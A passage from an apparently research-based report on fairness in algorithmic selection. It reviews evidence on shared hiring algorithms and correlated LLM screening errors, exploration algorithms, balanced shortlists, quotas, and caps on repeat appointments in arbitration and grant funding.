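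Sharing an algorithm can also hurt employers, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, two firms hire in turn. If both use the same ranking, the first hires the top candidate and the second has to take the next one. If they rank candidates separately, the second firm often still gets its own first choice. Ranking separately can help more than the shared algorithm's extra accuracy. Yet each firm may do better by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both can end up worse off than if neither had switched.

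### Do different models make the same mistakes?

When employers buy different models, the models' errors are less independent than the employers might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models tended to share more errors, even when they came from different companies.

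Kim and colleagues then had 20 models score 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. They simulated 20 firms filling the same kind of job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose independently at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. With one shared model, the figure would be 75 percent, because every firm would interview the same quarter. Using different models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview than sharing one would, though some of those rejected everywhere were probably poor matches for the job.

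Bone and colleagues found that much of the agreement between models arises in post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. They asked ten models to choose one applicant from each pair, so each applicant had about an even chance of being chosen. If the models had decided independently, about 1 percent of applicants would have been rejected by at least nine of the ten. The actual figure was 5.6 percent before post-training and 17.3 percent afterwards.

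Most of that increase came from closer agreement about something other than race, gender or age, probably qualifications. This is partly a good sign, because a weaker applicant should lose to a stronger one whichever model decides. However, Castleman (2026) found in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that many models can't consistently identify the better-qualified candidate, so agreement between models doesn't prove they are right. Bone and colleagues also tested fairly small models on short profiles instead of full résumés.

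A shared model might also give different answers about the same résumé. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested each résumé 20 times per model because answers can vary even at a temperature of zero. Employers also write different prompts and job descriptions. The example of ten identical decisions is therefore an extreme case.

### Can shared screening help anyone?

When firms share a screening algorithm, the applicants it ranks highly can benefit from more choice of employer, according to *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023). A candidate with ten job offers can accept only one, and the other nine firms then move down their lists, so sharing an algorithm doesn't have to reduce the number of people hired. In the paper's model, the added choice raises applicants' overall welfare, but firms end up with weaker hires.

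Kim and colleagues found some support for this when they simulated 60 applicants competing for 30 jobs. Those who got jobs were happiest with their employers when every firm used the same model. But this measure leaves out the people who got no job. With a single ranking, the same lower half would miss out every time, whereas independent rankings would spread the rejections across more applicants.

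Shared screening also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. Applying for 30 jobs instead of one made an applicant only about twice as likely to be hired when all firms used one model, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random. This could help people who can't keep applying for months, though not those the model underrates.

Employers got the best results by using the latest model from each of several companies. These models shared more errors than randomly selected models did, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that shared algorithms seem to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market. However, the same people can keep losing out even when overall welfare holds up.

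*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical reply, questions whether a shared algorithm makes a candidate more likely to be rejected for every job. It may not, because human recruiters aren't independent either. They read the same CV, and if ten of them all want experience, a beginner will get ten rejections without any software. But Bone and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which racial discrimination varied widely between employers, so a candidate rejected by one might still have had a fair chance at another. Neither Kim's team nor Bone's measured how often human recruiters reject the same good candidate, so their results can't show whether AI shuts out more people than recruiters did.

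### How widely do employers use these tools?

Most large employers probably use some AI in hiring. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* cites an estimate that 98.4 percent of Fortune 500 companies do, and Bone and colleagues cite surveys that put the share of British companies at 62 percent. These figures don't measure how many employers use a model to reject applicants before anyone reads their applications, or how many rely on the same model.

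The best evidence from real hiring comes from Pymetrics, a company whose tool scores candidates on short computer games instead of résumés. Researchers tracked 4 million applications and found that the same applicants repeatedly failed the screening at different employers, according to Allwork.Space's *Study Finds AI Hiring Tools May Be Rejecting The Same Candidates* (2026). In *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, who ran the study, also report racial disparities. The study shows that repeated rejection happens in practice, but it doesn't show that a short work history causes it, because the tool scores only games.

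Audits of individual employers are likely to miss this repeated rejection. New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely studied what happens when several firms share one. An auditor would need to follow the same applicants across employers, which usually only the vendor can do.

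## Does exploration give newcomers a chance without lowering quality?

Exploration means choosing some candidates because little is known about them, in order to learn how good they are. In the most detailed test so far, on a large American company's past job applications, an exploring algorithm would have given Black and Hispanic applicants more than twice the share of interviews that recruiters gave them. The company would probably also have hired a larger share of the people it interviewed. An algorithm that never explored did slightly better than the exploring one on this hiring rate, but chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

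### A bonus for uncertainty

A widely used way to explore is the upper confidence bound rule, which judges each candidate by an optimistic estimate:

score = predicted success + multiplier × standard error

The standard error measures how far the prediction could easily be from the truth, and it shrinks as the number of cases grows. A common multiplier is 1.96, which statisticians also use for a 95 percent confidence interval.

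Suppose an employer has interviewed many applicants of one type and only a few of another, and predicts how often an interview will lead to a hire.

| Type of applicant | Predicted success | Standard error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Unfamiliar, at first | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Unfamiliar, after more interviews | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.31 |

An ordinary system would interview the familiar type, but this rule starts with the unfamiliar one. If later interviews confirm the prediction of 0.25, the bonus shrinks and the rule returns to choosing the familiar type. If the true rate is 0.35, the employer has found a better group of applicants that the ordinary system would have kept ignoring.

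A success rate of 25 percent has a standard error of 0.08 after about 30 interviews. After about 60 more, the unfamiliar type's score drops below 0.34. Each of those additional interviews was five percentage points less likely to succeed, so the employer lost only about three hires by running the trial.

The rule could also give another chance to the better applicants in the earlier example, whom a funder dropped after five unlucky grants. But the bonus would have to depend on the number of cases and not on their results, because a bonus based on the standard error would be zero after five failures in five tries. Raising a language model's temperature also makes it name less likely people more often, but the model doesn't learn from how those people perform.

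### An exploring algorithm at a Fortune 500 company

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested the rule on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants at the résumé stage, yet only about one interview in ten led to a hire.

The researchers trained two algorithms on the results of interviews from 2016 and 2017. Each algorithm then chose whom to interview from nearly 40,000 later applicants, selecting as many as the recruiters had. Both started with the same predictions of who would be hired. The ordinary algorithm, which used supervised learning, picked the applicants with the highest predictions. The exploring algorithm added a bonus to each prediction, with a multiplier of 1.96, that was larger for applicants whose education, work history and other details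 were unusual in its data. Both retrained after every 100 applicants.

| Who chose | Black or Hispanic share of those interviewed | Interviews that led to a hire |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 32% (estimate) |
| Exploration | 24.3% | 27% (estimate) |

Exploration therefore did better than the recruiters on both measures, but it produced about five fewer hires per hundred interviews than supervised learning. That gap may be temporary, because the two algorithms had almost identical estimated hiring rates by the end of the 16-month test, though the estimates for shorter periods were noisy.

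Black and Hispanic applicants made up about 13 percent of the pool, so the exploring algorithm gave them nearly twice their share of interviews, although it had no diversity target. Their exploration bonuses were slightly larger on average, partly because the data contained fewer people like them. Women made up 34 percent of the recruiters' choices, compared with 41 percent under supervised learning and 38 percent under exploration.

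### Estimating results for people nobody interviewed

The recruiters' hiring rate is a simple count, but the algorithms' rates are estimates because the company never interviewed many of the people the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues dealt with these missing outcomes in three ways.

They first looked only at applicants the company had interviewed. Those with high scores from either algorithm were more likely to be hired, while those whom recruiters would typically favour were no more likely to be hired than the rest. Where the supervised algorithm and a model of the recruiters' preferences favoured different applicants, the company had hired 17 to 20 percent of the algorithm's choices and 5 to 8 percent of the model's. However, the recruiters may have been most useful earlier, when they rejected hopeless applicants before the interview stage.

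To include people without interviews, the researchers gave more weight to interviewed applicants who resembled them. If recruiters interview one in 20 applicants with a certain kind of record, and the algorithm would choose them all, each interviewed applicant counts as 20. This method produced the estimates of 32 and 27 percent. It assumes that recruiters saw nothing important that the data left out, which is plausible because they never met the applicants. But recruiters could see which university someone had attended, while the algorithms were given only broader facts, such as whether the university was highly ranked.

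The last method tested that assumption using the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were much more lenient than others. If recruiters could spot hidden talent, the few applicants whom strict recruiters let through should have been hired more often than those whom lenient recruiters let through, but they were not.

The same lottery also identified borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. Among them, those with high exploration scores were more likely to be hired than those with low ones, and more likely to be Black or Hispanic. Those with high supervised-learning scores were also more likely to be hired, but less likely to be Black or Hispanic. This supports the direction of the main results, though borderline applicants alone can't confirm the exact figures.

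### Hiding race and setting a quota

The law may bar an employer from treating applicants differently by race, so Li and colleagues also ran the exploring algorithm without data on race, ethnicity or gender. The Black and Hispanic share of the applicants it chose fell from 24 to 14 percent, and the estimated hiring rate fell slightly. The new share was still higher than the recruiters' and close to the share in the applicant pool, but the gain over the recruiters was roughly two-thirds smaller.

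The Asian share rose from 43 to 63 percent when the algorithm no longer had data on applicants' race. Most applicants were Asian, so the algorithm had given them smaller bonuses when race was included. Once it was removed, their less common degrees and jobs stood out. Who benefits from exploration therefore depends heavily on which details the algorithm uses to measure how unusual someone is.

The researchers then tried a quota that required the supervised algorithm's choices to match the make-up of the applicant pool. Its estimated hiring rate was about 10 percent, no better than the recruiters'. The researchers attribute this to applying the quota to each batch of 100 applicants, which meant the algorithm had to pick about one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch, whether the batch contained several strong ones or none.

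This is weak evidence against quotas in general. To match the pool, the algorithm had to move only about a tenth of its interviews from one group to another. Even if the interviews it gave up were average and none of the replacements led to a hire, the rate would have fallen only from 32 to about 29 percent. The rest of the drop must come from the rigid timing or from errors in the estimate. An employer that applied a quota over a whole year might lose much less.

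### What past data can't show

Because the test used past data, the algorithms could learn only from people whom the recruiters had also chosen. If the exploring algorithm chose 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it could learn only from those five. Its estimates stayed uncertain, so it kept giving theatre graduates a large bonus. A live version would have learned faster, so the 24.3 percent figure may overstate how many Black and Hispanic applicants it would keep choosing.

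Neither algorithm showed clear signs of learning during the test, so the researchers ran a simulation in which Black applicants steadily improved until the company would have hired all of them. The exploring algorithm detected the improvement much sooner than the supervised one, which rarely chose Black applicants and so had little evidence of it. When the researchers instead simulated a decline in minority applicants' quality, the exploring algorithm sharply reduced the number it chose. Exploration gives an unfamiliar group a chance to prove itself but doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will keep choosing as many of its members.

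This study counted applicants as successful if the company hired them, so the algorithms may partly have learned what its interviewers liked. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings, too few to train a model to predict good work. Among rated employees, those the algorithms favoured tended to do somewhat better and those recruiters favoured tended to do somewhat worse, but all had already passed the company's interviews.

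A more important limit for cumulative advantage is that the bonus goes to unusual types of applicant, and most beginners are not unusual. A new graduate with a common degree resembles thousands of others in the data, so she gets only a small bonus even though nobody knows how good she is. The main results cover race, ethnicity and gender, so they don't show whether people with short careers benefited.

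Li and colleagues also found no reports in industry surveys of employers using exploring algorithms. The commercial tools they knew about appeared to use supervised learning. *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations* reports a live experiment with a conventional recommender in an online job market. Employers with technical vacancies filled 20 percent more of them when they received recommendations, but the people they recruited this way were statistically indistinguishable from those employers found themselves.

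### Groups that stay underrated

Employers have little reason to explore for one another's benefit, and *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) shows how this can keep a group underrated indefinitely. In the paper's model, employers hire one after another and see how every earlier hire turned out. A majority and a minority group are equally able, but employers judge each group's applications by how past hires from that group turned out, since the same reference or grade may mean different things in different groups. No employer is prejudiced, and each hires the person who looks best.

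If the first few minority hires happen to do badly, employers underrate the group. This error corrects itself when each employer sees one candidate from each group, because sometimes the majority candidate is weak, the employer hires the minority candidate, and the result improves the estimate. But when each employer sees many majority candidates, at least one nearly always looks good, so nobody hires from the minority again.

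The danger can arise without an extreme imbalance. In the version that Komiyama and Noda analysed mathematically, each job has one minority candidate, and the danger arises when there are more than log₂ N majority candidates per job, where N is the number of hires. For 1,000 hires that is about ten to one, a ratio that newcomers could easily face in a database full of established arbitrators.

Underrating good people also makes the hires worse. Komiyama and Noda measure this by adding up, over all hires, the gap in expected skill between the best available candidate and the person hired. If nobody intervenes, the expected total grows roughly in proportion to the number of hires, N. Under the upper confidence bound rule, it grows roughly as √N, so with 100 times as many hires, the average gap per hire falls to about a tenth.

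An individual employer would still rather hire the person with the best ordinary estimate. Komiyama and Noda therefore propose that a government pay the employer a subsidy equal to the candidate's bonus, which in the earlier example is 0.16 of the value of a successful hire. A cheaper version ends the subsidy once the data on a group are good enough, after which the natural variety among candidates is enough for learning to continue. Its total cost hardly grows with the number of hires.

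They also studied the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. An interview can reveal strengths missing from a candidate's record, so the rule breaks the trap if interviews are informative. A permanent rule, though, keeps denying interviews to majority candidates who really are the second-best in a large field. In a simulation of 1,000 hires, ending the rule after the first 100 produced fairer hiring and smaller losses than never having the rule.

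All this assumes that the groups are equally able. If they were not, fairness and efficiency could conflict. Evidence from outside the model suggests that temporary help can work but that its timing matters. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Miller in which temporary affirmative action led to lasting gains in minority representation. Komiyama and Noda cite a laboratory experiment by Dianat, Echenique and Yariv in which the gains soon faded if the policy ended before people had changed their beliefs.

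### Hiring beginners to see how they do

The strongest evidence from a live setting that a first chance helps individual newcomers comes from an experiment that did not use an exploring algorithm. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2014) hired 952 randomly selected workers in an online marketplace and then gave each a brief or detailed public evaluation. Being hired substantially improved the workers' later employment, and a detailed evaluation helped more than a brief one.

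Pallais argues that employers hire too few beginners because they pay for information that other employers can use for free. The first employer bears the cost if a beginner does badly, but if she does well, her public evaluation lets every other employer compete for her. The problem would disappear if beginners could cover the cost of their own trial, for instance by accepting low wages at first.

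In *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets*, Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025) investigated why newcomers rarely offer to work for less. On a large freelancing site, only 17 percent of inexperienced applicants for data-entry jobs asked for less than the advertised budget. The researchers sent 2,812 applications to 703 jobs from profiles they had created, some with a work history and some without. Employers preferred experienced workers, but they were more likely to respond to applicants who asked for 20 percent less, and the effect was larger for beginners.

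Many beginners feared that a low price would make them look bad. When the researchers told some of them that an employer would not judge quality by price, the share who asked for less pay rose from 5.5 to 20.5 percent. Telling beginners their results on a test job also had an effect, but only on those who had done well. Learning this by trial and error would take a typical worker about 200 applications and $290 in fees.

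A first job does not help everyone. Ahmed and colleagues summarise earlier research, including Pallais's, as showing that public reviews help strong workers get more jobs but keep weak ones from getting any. A system that judged beginners on one job could therefore shut out a good worker who was unlucky. Paying for several trials would reduce that risk.

### Random places in a ranking

A recommender can also explore without estimating anyone's chances, by putting a few untested candidates in random places on its list. The computer scientists Pandey, Roy and colleagues proposed this for search engines in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*. Their method groups together all the pages that no monitored user has visited. For each place on the list, the search engine has a 10 percent chance of picking a page from this group, and otherwise picks the most popular page left. The method can keep the top result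 fixed, so that people looking for a well-known page still find it.

They tested a simpler version on a website of jokes and quotations with 962 volunteers. For half of the visitors, the site ranked items by how many people had voted them funny. For the other half, it also inserted all the unseen items in random order, starting at place 21. Over the last 15 days, the share of "funny" votes was about 60 percent higher in the second group. New material raised overall quality because some of it was better than the established favourites.

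The result is encouraging but rests on one comparison. Visitors in each group influenced what later visitors in the same group saw, so the experiment amounted to one run with promotion and one without. The experiment with 48 songs showed that such runs can differ a lot by chance.

In the researchers' simulations of larger collections, 10 percent randomness gave most of the possible benefit, and the benefit was greater when pages lasted longer. That suits people with long careers, since a good arbitrator discovered early could serve for decades. But randomness was unnecessary when people visited every page so often that good ones became known anyway. The simulated pages could also receive any number of visits, unlike a human expert, and a bad joke takes only a few seconds of a reader's time. Random promotion wastes more trials on weak candidates than the upper confidence bound rule, so it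 is less suitable when each trial takes a lot of time or money.

### Who pays for a trial?

An employer who interviews an unfamiliar applicant bears most of the burden and also learns from the result. When an unfamiliar arbitrator hears a case, the parties bear the burden, but they have only one dispute, so the benefit of learning how good she is goes to her and to parties in later cases. A party could reasonably object if an institution chose the arbitrator partly to collect data.

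An institution could reduce the risk by giving newcomers small disputes or one of three seats, and it could share the cost by lowering its fees. A newcomer could also charge less, as on the freelancing site, but a party with millions at stake would save little compared with what it could lose.

Learning about individual arbitrators would also be slow. An arbitrator with one case a year would have only five results after five years. Even if everyone agreed on what counted as success, the standard error of her success rate would be about 0.2. With a multiplier of 1.96, her bonus would be about 0.4, larger than most plausible differences in ability, so the rule would mostly favour whoever had the fewest cases. It would work better if the institution first learned about groups, such as former judges or lawyers from a particular region, but it would then be judging individuals by their group again.

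Institutions could use cheaper tests to assess newcomers before appointing them. *Making the Cut* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2019) presents algorithms for selecting applicants in stages, from reading applications to more expensive interviews. One algorithm picks out the borderline applicant whose assessment is most uncertain for another review. In simulations based on admissions to a large American doctoral programme in computer science, the algorithms chose better groups of students at the same cost, or similar groups at a lower cost. An arbitration institution could similarly use interviews or practice cases to reduce the risk of appointing an unsuitable newcomer to a real dispute.

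Exploration is easier in peer review. An editor can invite a newcomer alongside two experienced reviewers and see the newcomer's report within weeks or months. If the report is weak, the editor can give it little weight, although the author may already have spent time answering it.

Springer Nature could reserve one in ten of its recommendations for people who have never reviewed for it. At its 2025 rate, that would give editors more than 40,000 such names a year. The publisher could learn only about the people editors invited, because it would have no reports from the rest.

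## What have quotas, caps and balanced shortlists achieved?

Balanced shortlists have put more women in front of recruiters and, in one experiment, made employers more likely to choose a woman first. Adding women to selection committees has worked less well, and in Italy and France it seems to have reduced women's chances.

Quotas and balanced shortlists act on groups. A quota for women can reserve final places, places on the shortlist or seats on the committee, and an institution could fill any of these with the same few women every year. A cap limits how often an institution can choose or fund one person, so it acts directly on repeat winners, but there is much less evidence on caps than on quotas.

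### Reserving the final places

The most encouraging evidence on quotas for final selections comes from politics. *Gender Quotas in Hiring Committees* (Deschamps, 2018), a working paper, summarises research on Indian villages that were chosen at random to reserve council leadership posts for women. In later years, women in those villages were more likely to win local elections, and voters' attitudes to women leaders improved.

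Norway's quota for company boards had narrower effects. Women on boards were better qualified than before and earned more, but women lower down in the companies did not benefit. Another study found that the quota reduced the companies' value. Arbitration and peer review may resemble company boards more than village government, because few people see how an arbitrator or reviewer performs, whereas a whole village can watch a woman govern.

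### How a representative re-ranking works

A re-ranking algorithm applies a quota to every part of a shortlist. It reorders candidates whom a recommender has already scored, so it can't add invented people, as a language model might when asked for a balanced list.

Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe the version that LinkedIn adopted. The operator sets a target share p for each group. Among the first k names, the group should then have

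at least pk, rounded down, and at most pk, rounded up

The algorithm fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the algorithm picks that group's best remaining candidate. Otherwise, it picks the best remaining candidate from any group that has not reached its maximum.

Suppose women make up 40 percent of the qualified candidates, but the ten highest scores all belong to men. The first two places go to men. The minimum number of women in the top three is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, rounded down to one, so the best-scoring woman gets third place. Women also get the fifth, eighth and tenth places.

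An editor who looks at only two names would still see two men. The guarantee is weaker for small groups, since a group that makes up a tenth of the pool is guaranteed no place in the first nine. The order within each group stays the same, so if the scores reward a long record, the most established women will rise first. LinkedIn defined the groups by gender, but an operator could instead separate newcomers from people with earlier appointments.

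LinkedIn tested the algorithm for three weeks in 2018 on its Recruiter service, which companies use to search for candidates. Half of the several hundred thousand users in the test got the re-ranked results. For each search, the target was the gender mix of everyone who met the recruiter's criteria. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33 to 95 percent. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates answered positively changed significantly, and LinkedIn extended the algorithm to all Recruiter users.

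The rise to 95 percent mainly confirms that the software worked as intended. Geyik and colleagues did not report how many messages went to women, or whom the companies hired. Recruiters may have contacted more women, or they may have scrolled further to find the people they would have contacted anyway. The target also depends on the search criteria, so beginners will still be missing if a recruiter asks for ten years' experience.

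### Do employers undo the re-ranking?

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested how people choose from re-ranked lists. They asked 1,079 online workers to act as employers and rank their top four of ten candidates for each of three jobs. The candidates' records came from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and each list had seven men and three women. Some participants saw TaskRabbit's own ranking, some a random order and some a list re-ranked with LinkedIn's method, which put the women second, fourth and sixth.

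The table shows the percentage of women among participants' first choices, followed by the percentage among all four choices.

| Order of the list | Moving | Event staffing | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaskRabbit's ranking | 10.3 / 23.3 | 15.6 / 29.9 | 20.7 / 28.5 |
| Random | 22.0 / 27.3 | 22.3 / 30.5 | 24.5 / 31.3 |
| Re-ranked | 27.7 / 28.5 | 28.7 / 32.4 | 27.8 / 32.9 |

Re-ranking had its largest effect on first choices, which matter most when an employer hires only one person. In all three jobs, it brought women's share of first choices close to 30 percent, their share of the candidates. But a random order achieved more than half of that gain in every job, so removing TaskRabbit's order accounted for much of it.

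Participants could still see each candidate's record, which limited the effect. In one set, the women had completed 7, 41 and 141 tasks, while two of the men had completed more than 450. Re-ranking raised the women's share of first choices in this set to only 12 to 17 percent, depending on the job. This comparison is the closest to cumulative advantage, and it suggests that a higher place on the list only partly makes up for a shorter record.

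Some employers' gender preferences also affected whom they chose. After accounting for records and rank, Sühr and colleagues found that participants were less likely to choose women for moving jobs than for event staffing. But a few participants deliberately chose equal numbers of men and women, and some picked people from the bottom of the list to "give inexperienced candidates a chance". The participants had little at stake, though, since they earned less than a dollar each and never had to work with anyone they chose.

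### When does a reserved shortlist place raise quality?

The Rooney Rule, which began in American football in 2002, reserves an interview for a minority candidate. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, worked out when this would make the finalists better. Critics worry that it replaces strong finalists with weaker ones.

In the model, a committee picks two finalists from a majority group and a minority group. Potential follows the same power law in both groups, in which the chance that someone's potential is at least t is 1/t^(1+δ). A smaller δ (delta) means that a few people stand further above everyone else. The committee judges majority candidates correctly but divides each minority candidate's potential by β (beta), which measures its bias.

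The rule changes the result only if both finalists would otherwise have come from the majority. The committee then has to replace the weaker finalist with the minority candidate it ranks highest. Quality rises if, on average, she is better than the finalist she replaces.

The simplest case is extreme bias, where the committee ranks every majority candidate above every minority one. Let α (alpha) be the number of minority candidates for each majority candidate, and let M be the expected potential of the best majority candidate. When there are many applicants,

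second-best majority candidate = M × δ/(1 + δ)

best minority candidate = M × α^(1/(1 + δ))

The reserved place therefore raises expected quality if

α > (δ/(1 + δ))^(1 + δ)

With δ = 1, the rule raises expected quality only if α, the ratio of minority to majority candidates, is more than a quarter. If there are 30 minority candidates for every 100 majority ones, the best minority candidate has an expected potential of 0.55M, compared with 0.50M for the person she replaces. With only 20, her expected potential would be 0.45M, so the rule would lower quality. When δ is 0.1, the top few candidates are much further ahead of the rest, and about 7 minority candidates per 100 majority ones are enough for the rule to raise quality.

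When the bias is less extreme, the rule improves the expected quality of the finalists only if the bias exceeds a threshold. With δ = 1, the threshold in Kleinberg and Raghavan's formula is a β of about 1.85 if the two groups are the same size, and about 2.9 if the minority is half as large. A committee would have to undervalue minority candidates by nearly half in the first case, or by almost two-thirds in the second, to reach it. A milder bias would still be unfair, but using the rule to correct it would lower expected quality.

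The rule can also raise average quality while making many individual choices worse. With extreme bias and 30 minority candidates per 100, the new finalist is better than the one she replaces only about 41 percent of the time, but she is sometimes so much better that average quality still rises. An institution that judged the rule by counting successes and failures could therefore wrongly conclude that the rule had failed.

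For a place reserved for newcomers, β would measure how much selectors undervalue people with short records. The case for reserving the place is weaker if newcomers are less able on average, because equal ability is an assumption of the model.

The model also covers only one decision. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) considers the longer run, in which a panel might become less biased as it sees how good minority candidates are. If so, β could eventually fall below the threshold, and the rule would no longer raise quality. This would be another reason to make such a rule temporary, as Komiyama and Noda's simulation suggested.

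### More women on the committee

Some countries have tried putting more women on selection committees, on the theory that men may favour men they know or undervalue women's work, and that women on the committee would correct this.

*Does the Gender Composition of Scientific Committees Matter?* (Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva, 2017) analyzes about 100,000 applications for the national qualifications that Italy and Spain required of future professors. Both countries drew evaluators at random, so similar candidates faced committees with different numbers of women.

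In Italy, 38 percent of men and 35 percent of women qualified. Adding one woman to a committee of five reduced women's chance of success, relative to men's, by about 1.8 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. In Spain, where committees had seven members, adding a woman had no clear overall effect. It seemed to help women applying for full professorships by about 1.7 points and hurt those applying for associate professorships by about 1 point.

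Individual votes from Italy help to explain this. Women on the committees were only slightly more favourable to female candidates than the men were, and the difference could have been due to chance. But each additional woman on a committee reduced female candidates' chance of getting a man's vote by about 1.2 percentage points relative to male candidates. The committees with more women did not choose noticeably better or worse researchers.

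Committees with a majority of women were very rare, so Bagues and colleagues mostly compared committees with no women to committees with a few. Their results may not apply to balanced committees.

Evidence from France is closer to that case. Since 2015, French law has required academic hiring committees to be at least 40 percent women and at least 40 percent men. Deschamps (2024), the published version of the French study, compared departments that had to add women to their committees with departments that already met the quota. The law significantly reduced women's chance of being hired, mainly where a man headed the committee. It had little effect on whether women applied.

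The working paper used data on 455 committees at three universities and estimated that about 38 percent more women would have been hired after the reform if it had not affected the departments that had to change. Part of this gap may come from women doing better in the comparison departments after 2015, and the effect across all departments was close to zero. These results suggest that the quota did not help women and probably hurt them in fields where few women had sat on committees before.

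It is unclear why men's decisions changed. In Stockholm University's *Study Reveals Gender Quotas in Academic Hiring May Hinder Women's Chances*, Deschamps suggests that men may have expected their female colleagues to favour women and voted to offset this. They may also have felt that accepting the quota proved their fairness, or resented the quota. He estimates that sitting on a hiring committee takes about a week, and this work mostly does not count towards promotion. Where there are few senior women, a quota therefore takes up the same women's time repeatedly.

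### The ICC's twelve-month rule

Arbitration offers a rare example of a cap on how often one person is appointed. When the parties to an International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) case don't nominate an arbitrator, the ICC's Court, which supervises the cases, appoints one. According to ICC (2026), the Court will "in principle" not appoint the same person again within 12 months. That wording allows exceptions, and the rule doesn't limit how often parties can nominate the same person. The Court made 370 of the 1,386 arbitrator appointments in 2025, or 27 percent.

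Repeat appointments fell from 34 percent of the total in 2020 to 28 percent in 2025. The ICC counts a repeat as a second or later appointment in the same year, as the 2025 figures show. That year 998 people shared 1,386 appointments, so 388 appointments, or 28 percent, went to someone who already had one. Appointments in earlier years don't count, so the Court could follow its rule and still appoint the same 370 people every year.

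The fall is welcome, but the rule may not have caused it. Six percentage points are about 80 appointments at the 2025 caseload, few enough that changes in the Court's own choices could explain them. But parties may also have started choosing more widely. New cases fell from 929 to 881, and with fewer seats to fill, fewer people get two in a year by chance. If the Court already followed the rule in 2020, the rule alone can't easily explain a change after that date. The ICC could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing repeat appointments separately for the Court and the parties, and by counting them over five years instead of one.

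### Who appoints women?

The ICC's figures show that institutions and parties differ greatly in how often they choose women. In the table, co-arbitrators are the two arbitrators on a three-person tribunal who often choose its president.

| Who chose the arbitrator | Women in 2015 | Women in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ICC Court | 20% | 44.6% |
| Co-arbitrators | 6% | 30% |
| Parties | 7% | 23% |

The Court's lead over the parties in women's share of nominations grew from 13 to almost 22 percentage points, but the parties' relative increase was larger. Women's share of the parties' nominations more than tripled, while their share of the Court's slightly more than doubled.

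The kinds of case the Court handles probably explain part of the gap. The Court encourages the national committees that propose arbitrators to suggest new or young people for simpler cases, and its appointees are six years younger than average. Women arbitrators are younger than men on average, so a preference for younger people would bring in more women. Parties with large sums at stake may be more cautious.

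ICSID also seems more willing than the parties to look beyond the most established arbitrators, as Langford and colleagues' figures on annulment committees suggested. An AI tool that institutions use to make their own appointments may therefore be better able to bring in less established arbitrators than one that parties' lawyers use.

In 2025 the ICC's women arbitrators averaged 1.43 appointments each, slightly more than the men's 1.37. An institution that tracked only gender would not notice if a small group of women were becoming the new insiders.

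### Limits on grants

Research funders have found caps hard to introduce. In May 2017, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed a points system called the Grant Support Index. An ordinary R01 research grant would count for seven points, and scientists going above 21 points, or three such grants, would have to explain how they would reduce their other commitments. The agency said that 10 percent of the researchers it funded received over 40 percent of the money.

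Many scientists objected that the plan would punish productive laboratories and discourage collaboration, since shared grants also earned points. NIH dropped it a month later and promised more money for early- and mid-career researchers instead. The episode shows how strongly established researchers can resist a cap, but because the cap never took effect, it provides no evidence of how it would have affected science or newcomers.

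NIH now limits applications instead of grants. Since September 2025, a lead researcher can submit no more than six a year. The agency introduced the limit partly because AI tools make it easy to produce many applications, and one researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Traag and colleagues found that earlier winners' advantage seems to come mainly from applying again more often, so limiting applications addresses the likely cause. But six a year is probably too many to restrain most past winners.

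A cap also doesn't guarantee that the place it frees will go to a newcomer. If a funder turns away its most successful applicant, the money may go to the next most successful, and newcomers' share of the funding may not change. An institution that wants newcomers would have to combine a cap with places reserved for them.

### What the law allows

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act generally forbids employers from choosing people by race or sex. In 1979 and 1987, the Supreme Court allowed narrow, temporary plans to correct a clear imbalance, but a fixed hiring quota carries a high legal risk. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court held that white, male or heterosexual employees don't need stronger evidence than anyone else to bring a claim. Under federal guidance from March 2025, the ban also covers shortlists, so employers can't put someone on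 an interview slate or leave them off because of race or sex. Moving candidates up or down a ranking because of their sex could be challenged on the same grounds.

Arbitrators and peer reviewers usually aren't employees, so Title VII may not cover them. But Section 1981, another federal law, forbids racial discrimination in contracts. In 2024 a federal appeals court relied on it to block a grant competition open only to businesses owned by Black women.

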